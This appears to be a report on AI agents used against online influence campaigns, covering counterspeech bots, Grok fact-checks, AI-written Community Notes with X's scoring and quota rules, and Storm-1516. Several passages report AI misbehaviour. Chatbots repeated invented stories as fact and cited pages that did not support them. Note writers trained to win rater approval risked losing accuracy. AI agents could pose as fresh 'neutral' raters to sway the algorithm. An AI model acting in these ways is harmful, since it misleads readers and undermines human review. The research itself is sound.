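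In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked bystanders what they thought of such replies, but on a simulated forum. They recruited 52 people aged 18 to 27 through the Chinese app WeChat. All were interested in sensitive topics and opposed to hate speech, but usually kept quiet in public discussions. Participants each read eight hateful posts, all followed by a reply from "Civilbot", which the forum labelled as its own bot. GPT-5 had written the replies.

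The study measured participants' ratings and stated intentions, not their behaviour on a real platform. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants gave Civilbot an average of 3.33 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Many found its arguments formulaic or shallow. After reading the replies, participants were only slightly more confident in countering hate speech and only slightly more willing to join the discussion.

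Interviews suggested that the small average effect might hide opposite reactions. Some participants said that a good reply gave them ideas for their own, while others felt that Civilbot had already spoken for them. A poor reply discouraged some people, who thought they couldn't answer the post if an AI couldn't, but it made others want to write a better one. Deployers should therefore check whether their agent adds to the replies people write or replaces them, because readers who see only a bot objecting may assume that no person does.

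Participants preferred replies that offered facts and reasoning to those that expressed emotion. One dismissed Civilbot's declarations of solidarity, saying "it's just typing words". But all the participants opposed hate speech from the start, and no comparison group saw the posts without replies. The study therefore can't show whether Civilbot would persuade someone undecided.

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 ways of setting up a Llama 2 model to answer toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. Replies improved when the model could see the earlier messages in the thread and some of the user's past comments, but several other kinds of tailoring made them worse. The paper's title, taken alone, might seem to contradict the experiment by Bär and colleagues.

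The two sets of findings are compatible, because Cima and colleagues asked crowd workers how persuasive the replies seemed, whereas Bär and colleagues measured what posters did. A detailed reply can impress an onlooker and still annoy the person it addresses. The onlooker's opinion matters more for an agent trying to reach bystanders, but people can rate a reply as persuasive without being persuaded by it.

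All of this evidence concerns hate and abuse. One experiment on political falsehoods put 1,450 Republicans in a simulated social media feed with invented posts endorsing real, mostly false statements by Donald Trump. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) gives an optimistic view of AI corrections. The finding concerns the spread of false posts, but the feed was artificial and the participants were paid volunteers.

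### What happens when users ask for the reply

Grok, which became available in X threads in March 2025, is by far the largest example of an AI that replies on request. When someone requests a reply, part of the consent problem goes away because at least one person wants it, though the author of the post usually doesn't.

Many people ask AI bots to check claims on X. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People also use Grok for other things. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Users wanted general information in 37 percent of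 them and wanted to verify a claim in 18 percent. The rest included arguments, jokes and requests for pictures.

Few people saw Grok's answers. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, probably because about 80 percent of the requests were themselves replies inside existing threads. Grok took less than three minutes to respond, but users who wanted to verify a post typically asked about six hours after it appeared.

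The main alternative on X is Community Notes, which is slower but puts corrections directly under the post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, October 2026) compared Grok with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Of these, 84.4 percent had no community note of any kind, and only 3.3 percent had one on display. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, while displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

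Not all of the 84.4 percent of these posts that went without a correction needed one. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 percent of the posts true. Of the posts it rated false, only 7 percent had a note on display. If Grok was usually right, most of the false posts that users asked about had no visible correction except Grok's own reply.

The posts that Grok rated true also matter, because X doesn't display Community Notes that only confirm a post is accurate. A reader who doubts a true report gets no help from those notes, but a bot can confirm the report when asked. This could help against campaigns that aim to make people distrust everything, which correcting falsehoods alone doesn't address. Wack and Warren didn't observe whether users believed Grok's answers.

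### How people react to Grok

Renault, Mosleh and Rand did test belief, in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by LLMs improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But reactions divided along party lines when the researchers told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they said it came from Perplexity. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity. An agent's brand can therefore affect who listens to it, even if its answers are identical to a rival's.

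Asking Grok may also protect the person making the correction. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that disputed false claims about topics like vaccines and elections. Of the 50 replies that people had written in their own words, 36 drew at least one personal attack within a day, while none of the 50 that involved Grok did.

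The contrast may have little to do with AI. The Grok group included people who had merely asked Grok whether a claim was true, which is milder than telling a stranger they are wrong. Caramancion also counted only attacks on the person making the correction, which would exclude insults directed at Grok. A fairer test would compare questions to Grok with equally polite questions to a human expert. Still, if the pattern holds up, it is an advantage for replies on request, because people who expect abuse often don't correct anyone.

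### How accurate is Grok?

Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers a little more than half the time, but fact-checkers don't agree with each other much more often. In an early sample of 100 posts, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64 percent of the time. Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 version of the research, which used 188 posts and found a much smaller gap, with 57.9 percent agreement for Grok-3 and 59.3 percent among the fact-checkers.

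Many posts mix true and false statements, and two careful people can reasonably rate them differently, so these figures don't mean that Grok is wrong 42 percent of the time. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of Grok's verdicts, it agreed with 84 percent of the "true" verdicts and 80 percent of the "false" ones that it could resolve. This is somewhat reassuring, but two models that search the same web pages may make the same mistakes.

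Bystanders often can't check the answers themselves. Only 30 percent of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no support.

Accuracy also seems to depend on how new the claim is. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties while fake and recycled war footage was flooding X. In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began questioning Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before it published its own fact-checks. It found multiple errors, including footage wrongly identified as coming from Iran or Israel, and concluded that chatbots are especially unreliable on breaking news.

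Chatbots did better in a test more directly relevant to influence campaigns. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots, which included ChatGPT and Gemini, did surprisingly well. The stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had already prepared fact-checks of them, whereas Full Fact asked its questions before putting its own answers online. The results probably differ because chatbots do well once people have investigated a story and published their findings. If so, an AI agent can spread human fact-checkers' work faster but can't replace it in the first hours after a story appears.

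*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports an experiment in which a model correctly identified 90 percent of false political headlines. Its fact-checks still didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found a more favourable result using different models and real posts from X. In both experiments, people's beliefs moved towards what the AI told them, so its mistakes are likely to do harm.

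### What changes when the poster is a bot?

The experiments on posters' behaviour are of little use when the poster is an AI agent. The stock warning was the only reply that worked in the experiment by Bär and colleagues, and if it worked at all, it was because people care about their reputations. A program running a fake account has no reputation to protect or conscience to appeal to. Bär and colleagues also excluded accounts that looked automated. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) compared how bots and humans responded to Twitter's measures against health misinformation. But its data come from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the paper calls for a new study of bots that run on LLMs.

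A deployer facing a bot can therefore stop trying to reform the poster and write only for bystanders. Tailoring a reply to the post becomes less risky, since an automated poster can't feel deceived or insulted. Civilbot's readers wanted facts and reasons, so a link to the election office's ballot count is likely to persuade them more than an appeal to the poster's better nature. The deployer would also need to measure success by whether readers' beliefs changed and whether fewer of them shared the post, rather than by deleted posts or politer language.

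Reaching those readers is harder than writing for them. The calculation about the false claim of discarded ballots assumed that 20,000 people would read the agent's reply. At 44 views each, about 450 replies would be needed to get 20,000 views, and some people would be counted more than once. A reply directly under a popular post would get more views than one deep in a thread, where Podolak and colleagues also found no reliable effect.

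The agent usually won't know whether it is answering a program. The Polish system misread 238 tweets when it only had to judge their content, and judging who is behind an account is often harder. An agent that guesses wrong will publicly accuse a real person of being a program, so it is safer to address only the claim, as with the researchers at the Social Research Center.

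## What happened when AI was allowed to write corrections on X?

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts. By June 2026, one program was writing more than half of the notes X displayed. This is by far the largest example of AI writing labelled corrections. Unlike a reply bot, an AI note writer can't publish anything by itself. Volunteers rate each note it proposes, and X displays the note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X described this arrangement as "Humans still in charge" in its announcement, quoted in PC Gamer (2025).

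Notes shown on misleading posts appear to slow their spread. In a study cited by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, reposts of misleading posts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. That study was done before AI writers joined. Much of what is known about the AI writers also comes from Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

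### From a flagged post to a displayed note

Users can request a note on a post, and X also counts weaker signals, such as someone asking Grok whether the post is true. X sorts the flagged posts into four feeds for AI writers. In June 2026 the smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day, all of which had drawn several requests for a note. The largest averaged about 24,400 a day and required only one weak signal. Posts move into smaller feeds as more people flag them, so a program that reads only the smallest feed gets the most promising posts, but late. The typical post there was already ten hours old, compared with three in the largest feed.

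Next, an AI program researches the post and drafts a note of up to 280 characters, which must include a link to a source, according to X's developer documentation. Anyone can build such a program. Language models sometimes invent links, so careful developers check them. *World's First AI Community Note* (nathanpmyoung) describes a program that opened the linked page and checked that its text supported the note. The bot in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* (Mahadevan) writes no note for most posts, often because the fact-check it finds covers a related topic rather than the post's claim.

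X's own program, the Community Writer, filters more heavily. One model first predicts whether a post is likely to get a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft up to three notes each. Other models, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors, try to weed out bad drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another compares it with 200 recent successes and failures. A third looks at screenshots of the post and the source. If a note says a video is old footage, for example, the source must contain the same video.

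Over four weeks in June, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for about 77,000 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and notes were displayed on 946. Its filters stopped almost nine in ten drafts before any person saw them, and raters did not approve about nine in ten of the rest. The Polish team that answered hate speech with GPT-4 rejected about a third of its drafts. A reply bot without reviewers has only its own software to filter drafts.

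Most of this filtering predicts what raters will like. X also gave one of the two Grok versions extra training on data about which notes people had found helpful. In the persuasion experiments, training a chatbot to be more convincing tended to make it less accurate, and training a note writer to win approval could do the same. The risk is probably smaller here, because raters can open the source and some will be looking for a reason to object. But Miller and colleagues judge the Community Writer by its ratings, views and speed, without independently checking its accuracy.

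Raters see a proposed note labeled as AI-written and mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's algorithm then classifies the note as helpful, not helpful or needing more ratings. Only notes classified as helpful appear to everyone, and in practice a note needs at least ten ratings to qualify.

### How the algorithm decides

The algorithm doesn't count votes. It tries to separate how good a note is from how well it suits the politics of the people rating it. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give the model at its core. It treats each rating, scored as 1, 0.5 or 0, as a sum:

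rating = μ + α + β + (γ × δ) + noise

- μ is the average of all ratings on the system.
- α is the rater's leniency, since some people mark almost everything as helpful.
- β is the note's own score, which decides whether X displays it.
- γ is the rater's viewpoint and δ is the note's viewpoint. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The software estimates every term from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best reproduce them. It assigns similar viewpoint values to people who tend to like the same notes. X doesn't ask raters about their politics, but in practice the viewpoint scale lines up closely with left and right.

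The algorithm scores a note by first subtracting the overall average, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint from each rating. It then adds up what remains and divides by the number of ratings plus a constant. The constant pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings.

Suppose two notes appear under the false post about the 4,000 postal ballots. Note A blames one party for spreading the rumour, while Note B gives the official count. The same ten people rate both, eight with a viewpoint of +1 and two with a viewpoint of −1. The overall average is 0.5, nobody is unusually lenient or harsh, the constant is 2, and X displays notes that score at least 0.40. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is simpler than the real software's, which estimates everything together.

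| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the eight people at +1 | All 1 | All 1 |
| Ratings from the two people at −1 | Both 0 | Both 1 |
| Simple average | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| What remains of each rating | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note's score | 0 ÷ 12 = 0 | 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 |
| Result | Not displayed | Displayed |

Four in five raters liked Note A, so it would easily win a majority vote, but viewpoint explains all of its ratings. The remainder is zero for both the eight supporters (1 − 0.5 − 0.5) and the two opponents (0 − 0.5 + 0.5). Viewpoint can't explain why both sides liked Note B, so the model attributes those ratings to the note itself.

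If only five people had rated Note B, and all had found it helpful, its score would have been 2.5 ÷ 7, or 0.36, too low for X to display it. A good note that arrives late can fail simply because too few people rate it.

The rule makes it hard for one political side to take over the system, whether people or machines write the notes. But it measures agreement rather than truth, so it can let through a false note that both sides believe or block a true one that one side rejects.

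### The entry test and the quota

A new AI writer must pass a test before raters see any of its notes. X checks the writer's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a software check for harassment and abuse. A model trained on past ratings also scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30 percent of the notes must score higher than the weakest 20 percent of notes that X has displayed, and no more than 30 percent may score as low as the weakest 5 percent.

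None of these checks establishes whether a note is true, and few programs fail them. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, 32 published notes for rating. Of the other 33, five failed on quality, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published.

The quota matters more, because it limits how many notes a program can submit each day according to how people rated its earlier ones. X uses a figure called the hit rate:

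hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes counted

A program with 30 helpful, 5 unhelpful and 65 undecided notes has a hit rate of (30 − 5) ÷ 100, or 25 percent. The allowance rises steeply with the hit rate.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The program in the example would qualify for the maximum of 500, although X also stops writers from submitting more than about five times their recent daily average. If it had submitted many more notes and ended up with 265 undecided ones instead of 65, its hit rate would have fallen to 8.3 percent and its allowance to 38. X partly accounts for obscure posts by leaving undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings out of one version of the calculation. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes on which they reached a verdict, the program may submit only two notes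 a day.

Of the notes by human writers that had a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4 percent were rated helpful and 9.0 percent unhelpful, a hit rate (helpful minus unhelpful) of 1.4 percent. Under these rules, an AI writer with that record could submit only five notes a day.

Under the quota, a note writer that posts more without earning approval loses the right to post, whereas an influence campaign gains by posting more even if nobody approves. A similar rule would be difficult to impose on reply bots because nobody systematically rates their replies.

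### Do raters prefer AI notes to human ones?

Raters seem to slightly prefer AI notes to those written by people. The best evidence comes from Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). They built an AI writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. These notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

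Among politically neutral raters, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher than the human ones on a 0-to-100 scale. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. It was also smaller among raters with more extreme views on either side. The algorithm depends on support from both sides, so an advantage with only some raters may not get many more notes displayed.

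X displayed 13.07 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18.02 percent of the human notes. The main reason appears to be timing. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while X gave the post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI's. The typical AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

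Li and Bakker tried to remove this difference by keeping only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then rerunning X's algorithm. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of the AI notes would also have been displayed, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71 percent of the time. The AI note was rated higher 15.8 percent of the time and the human note 13.2 percent.

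Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They more often said the AI notes had good sources and less often called them argumentative or biased. The AI notes were more likely to cite news agencies like Reuters, while almost a fifth of the human notes cited other material on X. But raters marked the note incorrect in similar shares of critical ratings, 24.0 percent for AI notes and 22.6 percent for human ones. The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie more in sourcing and tone than in accuracy.

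The AI's typical mistake was correcting posts that didn't need it. Raters who criticized a note said it wasn't needed 36.6 percent of the time when the AI wrote it and 25.7 percent when a person did, often because the AI had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an American think tank's study of seven months of data, found that the same complaint was the most common. Raters on Community Notes can stop a correction of a joke before the public sees it, but an unsolicited reply bot would post it without that check, which might make the bot's other corrections easier to dismiss.

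*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that, across the whole system, 14.1 percent of AI notes reached helpful status between February and early May 2026, compared with 9.0 percent of human notes. This doesn't contradict Li and Bakker, who compared notes on the same posts. People may write about any post, including many that too few raters will ever see, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged and lose their quota if they choose badly.

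### How X became the main author

X's Community Writer now dominates the system that X opened to outside developers. In June 2026, it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the notes that X displayed, according to Miller and colleagues. Its displayed notes got 55 percent of the views. When Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post and left them up, Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time.

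AI quickly came to write a large share of Community Notes. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the most prolific writer in November 2025 was an AI account, randomly named Zesty Walnut Grackle, that had published 1,143 notes since September. By May 2026, eight AI bots were writing half of all notes, according to Indicator, which said that power was passing to a tiny group of "hobbyists and researchers". However, the political scientist and disinformation researcher Renée DiResta writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

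Miller and colleagues point to several limits on the company's power. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else's programs and must pass the same test and stay within the same quota. X has published the program's code, the ranking algorithm and the ratings. Most importantly, human raters still decide which of the program's notes appear.

These safeguards let outsiders check much of what X reports. But X decides which posts enter the feeds, sets the quota and maintains the algorithm that turns ratings into a decision. It has trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data, while its terms forbid outside developers from using its interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model. Both of the Community Writer's models can search all public posts on X, whereas DiResta would have to pay for that access. Raters can reject a note that X's program proposes,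 but if the program doesn't write one, someone else must write it before they can approve it.

That is a particular concern when the misleading post comes from X's owner, Elon Musk, who DiResta says frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories. The published design includes no instruction for the Community Writer to spare Musk's posts, and other people can still write notes on them. Even so, a defender who uses this system depends on one company to keep running it fairly. Another risk is that a mistake in the underlying model could appear both in a proposed note and in a reply below it, since Grok already answers users' questions in threads. Some human notes have the same weakness, since 2.6 percent of those in Li and Bakker's data linked to Grok.

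Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as adding to human work rather than replacing it. In June, 42 percent of the posts with displayed notes had proposed notes only from AI, and 30 percent had them only from people. The number of notes displayed each day rose 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026.

A rough calculation suggests that this is mostly right. For every 100 notes that X displayed daily before AI writers arrived, it now displays 186. If the Community Writer still produces 52 percent of them, everyone else produces about 89, and some of those come from other AI programs. The number of displayed human notes has therefore probably fallen by more than a tenth. Some people may have stopped writing notes because a program had already written one, but the figures don't rule out other reasons.

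### A bot for the midterms

DiResta built an AI note writer to correct false claims about the American midterm elections of November 2026. It monitored requests for notes on election posts, searched for evidence and drafted corrections, using several models that checked one another's work. DiResta approved each note before submitting it for rating.

The first difficulty was getting the facts. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, as do social media platforms. An election official might explain an incident on Facebook, where anyone can read it but the bot may not be able to open it. If it can't, it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. DiResta's experience suggests that a real version of the agent that answered the false gardener might not have been able to open the election office's page.

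Often the facts needed to check a claim have also not been published yet. Rules about polling hours or voter identification are easy to check, but election rumours usually involve something that has just happened, such as a worker being filmed handling ballots oddly. Someone who knows the circumstances has to investigate, and on election day those people are busy running the election. In 2020 a federal agency, CISA, helped by running a "Rumor Control" website that answered viral claims quickly. It was in contact with local officials and had staff to write the explanations. Anyone trying to counter false claims may do more good by paying people to publish prompt, machine-readable facts than by building a better bot.

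The other difficulty was getting raters to agree, even on accurate and neutral notes. DiResta had already seen this in the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. Posts falsely claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, a prominent candidate. The Associated Press and California's governor were among those who disputed the claim. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, counted about fifty notes that tried to correct it, but X displayed none of them because raters couldn't agree.

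This is the most serious limit on AI note writers as a defence against influence campaigns. AI can supply more notes, faster and with better sources, but the Pratt rumour already had fifty notes, and another five hundred would have faced the same raters. If a campaign picks a claim that one political side badly wants to believe, that side will probably block the correction.

The problem may be widespread during elections. NewsGuard examined posts that made false claims about the midterms and found notes on only 13, leaving 93.1 percent without one, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). The figure doesn't separate posts whose accurate notes failed to win agreement from posts for which no one proposed a note, and more AI writers would help only with the second group.

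X could display more notes by requiring less agreement. That would probably have put a correction under some of the posts about Pratt, but it would also let through more notes that only one side accepts. People who distrust official fact-checkers might then distrust Community Notes too, and X required agreement largely to reach those people. For claims that split people along party lines, a defender needs another method, such as a reply that doesn't depend on a vote.

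### The people who rate the notes

Every AI note sent out for rating takes up volunteers' time, which is in short supply. In June 2026, 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of being displayed, whatever their quality.

The Community Writer uses volunteer raters' time fairly efficiently. Its notes received 22 percent of all ratings and made up 52 percent of the notes X displayed. A rating on one of its notes had a 29 percent chance of going to a note that X later displayed, compared with 17 percent for the best human writers. R Street recommends that X explore steering raters towards notes by the best writers to make better use of volunteers' time across the whole system.

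The Community Writer is efficient partly because notes that look likely to fail are dropped early. Another model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three. The program also avoids posts where a note seems unlikely to be displayed. Both practices save volunteers' time, but they probably steer the program away from bitterly disputed claims like the one about Pratt. If X judged the program by the harm that false posts do, instead of by the number of its notes that are displayed, it might accept a lower success rate on such claims.

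In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest changes. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that human feedback improved them, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. Yet only 1.8 percent reached helpful status. A typical collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one, and most people who rated the first version didn't rate the second. Some contributors didn't want to help at all, and about 5 percent of the suggestions objected to the use of AI in Community Notes. Asking volunteers to do more for each note seems to have worsened the shortage of ratings.

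When enough people rate a note, they catch at least some of AI's mistakes. According to Columbia Journalism Review, an AI note called Donald Trump a "private citizen" while he was president, and raters kept it from appearing. Zesty Walnut Grackle made an error about a video of the "No Kings" protests against Trump and later posted a correction to its own note.

But this check works only if the raters are independent, and campaigns have already tried to recruit them. Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked its subscribers to mark a note on one of its false claims as unhelpful. The note had already appeared on X, and about a day later it lost its helpful status. Columbia Journalism Review reports at least twenty other cases in which this channel and another urged subscribers to rate notes.

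AI agents could do the same without recruiting anyone, and a weakness in the algorithm would help them. Goyal and colleagues explain that it treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough of their ratings. Support from apparently neutral raters counts towards a note's score because the algorithm can't attribute it to their political views. A campaign with a few hundred new accounts could therefore look like a group of open-minded people, at least for a while. A rule that leaves the decision to human raters works only if X can tell which raters are human.

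Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, adjusted for viewpoint, matched the eventual consensus on notes' quality. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 presidential election. On heavily viewed notes, their version needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy as a simplified version of X's model. Simulated coordinated attacks also changed notes' scores much less under their version. This could ease both the shortage of ratings and the threat of fake raters, but patient attackers might rate uncontroversial notes sensibly for months before using their accounts on the notes they want to influence.

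## What can a defending AI do besides replying?

A defending AI can publish accurate material for people to find, warn readers privately, label suspicious posts, or post so much that a campaign's messages are harder to find. Some of these options may help where rebuttals and Community Notes are weakest. A rebuttal addresses what people believe about a claim, but a campaign can also succeed by changing what people talk about.

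### When a campaign only needs attention

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured this effect for a Russia-aligned campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516. The campaign invents stories and passes them from one outlet to another until ordinary people repeat them. The researchers chose 11 false stories from July 2023 to December 2024, all claiming that Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought something extravagant, such as a yacht or a French vineyard.

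In one of these stories, Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska's $1.1m Cartier haul* traces how the story spread from a site called NetAfrique to the Nation, a Nigerian publication, which labelled it a "sponsored post", meaning someone had paid for it to appear. Russian outlets then cited the Nation. DC Weekly, a site that looked like an American news publication, made the story seem more credible.

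Such stories are easy to study because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before. Warren and colleagues calculated what share of all X posts naming the president or his wife also contained a story's keywords, from four weeks before its release to four weeks after. They did the same for Google searches. Keywords can't separate accusations from debunkings, so the researchers also had a language model sort 40,000 randomly chosen posts by whether they supported claims of corruption, debunked them or did neither.

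| Share of posts or searches about the couple | Before release | Rise in release week | Rise one week later | Rise two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | 7.6 points | 0.9 points | None detected |
| X posts supporting claims of corruption | About 10% | 6.8 points | None detected | None detected |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | 5.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |

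The rise in posts alleging corruption shows that people weren't mentioning the stories mainly to debunk them. Each story's effect faded quickly, but the campaign kept releasing new ones. Warren and colleagues estimate that over the 18 months, allegations of corruption took up about 10 percent more of the conversation than they otherwise would have.

The study covered only 11 stories and had no control group, so other news in the same weeks could explain part of the rise. The language model also agreed with human coders on only 73 percent of test posts. But the jump in searches suggests that real people were curious about the stories. A French government investigation also found that Storm-1516 relied mainly on paid influencers, not networks of bots.

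The study didn't measure whether anyone's opinion of Zelenskyy changed. In an interview (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*), Linvill argues that this may not matter, because politicians can mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. If so, a reply that convinces every reader that the Cartier story is false could still leave Zelenskyy's supposed shopping as the main topic of discussion.

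Fact-checkers answered nearly all of the stories, often quickly, but posts supporting the claims of corruption outnumbered those debunking them by more than 27 to 1. AI agents could close that gap cheaply, but their replies might draw attention to the story. X users posted about the couple roughly 525,000 times in an average week, so the story's 7.6 percent share of the conversation would be about 40,000 posts. If an agent replied to each one and repeated the keywords, that share would rise to about 14 percent.

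That calculation counts all posts equally, but a reply that hardly anyone sees adds little attention. Warren and colleagues didn't test whether replies help a story spread, and the Polish experiment on hate speech found some evidence that replies reduce the likes a post gets. Still, a deployer that measures success by the number of rebuttals could end up publicising the campaign's story. It would be safer to reply only where a false story already has a large audience.

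### Does flooding the conversation work?

Dilution avoids this problem because the operator posts about something else. The main precedent is the Chinese government, long suspected of hiring as many as 2 million people to post as ordinary citizens. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, concluded that these writers were mostly trying to change the subject, rather than arguing for the government's side as many academics, journalists and activists had believed. They estimated that the government fabricates up to 448 million comments a year, according to Privacy International's *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public*. The comments avoid controversial issues and celebrate China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history and other symbols of the regime.

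King and colleagues' findings are good evidence that the Chinese government, an experienced propagandist, prefers distraction to argument. They are weaker evidence that distraction works, because the researchers inferred the purpose of the posts and didn't measure their effect on readers. The government also censors posts it dislikes, which most defenders can't do and shouldn't want to do. A defender who copied its method in full would also have to secretly run many fake personas.

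Dilution also affects honest posts. Suppose the campaign writes 300 posts about postal ballots in one evening and residents write 700. If the defender then adds posts about how to track a ballot, the residents' share of the total falls along with the campaign's.

| Posts the defender adds | Campaign's share | Residents' share | Defender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
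| 9,000 | 3% | 7% | 90% |

Every extra post reduces the campaign's share and the residents' share by the same proportion. Some residents may be asking why the county rejected their ballots, and at 9,000 posts their questions would be as hard to find as the campaign's posts.

Real feeds favour posts that get reactions, so thousands of dull posts about ballot tracking might barely appear, and the defender would achieve little. The operator could add fake likes and shares, but DiResta explains in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* (Georgetown McCourt School of Public Policy) that these mislead people about how many others support a position and sometimes crowd out genuine discussion.

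Schroeder and colleagues warn that defensive agents that flood a platform could crowd out human posts and cause the collapse they were meant to prevent. They also predict that when AI-written posts fill a feed, readers and ranking systems will rely more on follower counts and fame. Ordinary people would then lose attention to celebrities as well as to bots. One prominent post from the election office would give voters the same instructions without these risks.

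### What a chatbot finds when nobody has written the answer

People often look up a strange story after hearing it. In the Storm-1516 study, searches were still above normal two weeks after the release week, when the researchers could no longer detect extra discussion on X. If little reliable material exists on a subject, it is called a data void, and search engines and chatbots may draw on whatever a campaign has written.

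Campaigns can create a data void by inventing a person. In January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who they said had been training Ukrainian forces. No such instructor existed. The name had belonged to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so there was little else to find, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact, according to *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025).

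A more serious case occurred during the 2026 midterms. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the next morning, Google's Gemini, the AI Overview above Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation when asked about it. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. A voter who distrusted the video and tried to check it with one of these tools could have ended up more convinced that it was true.

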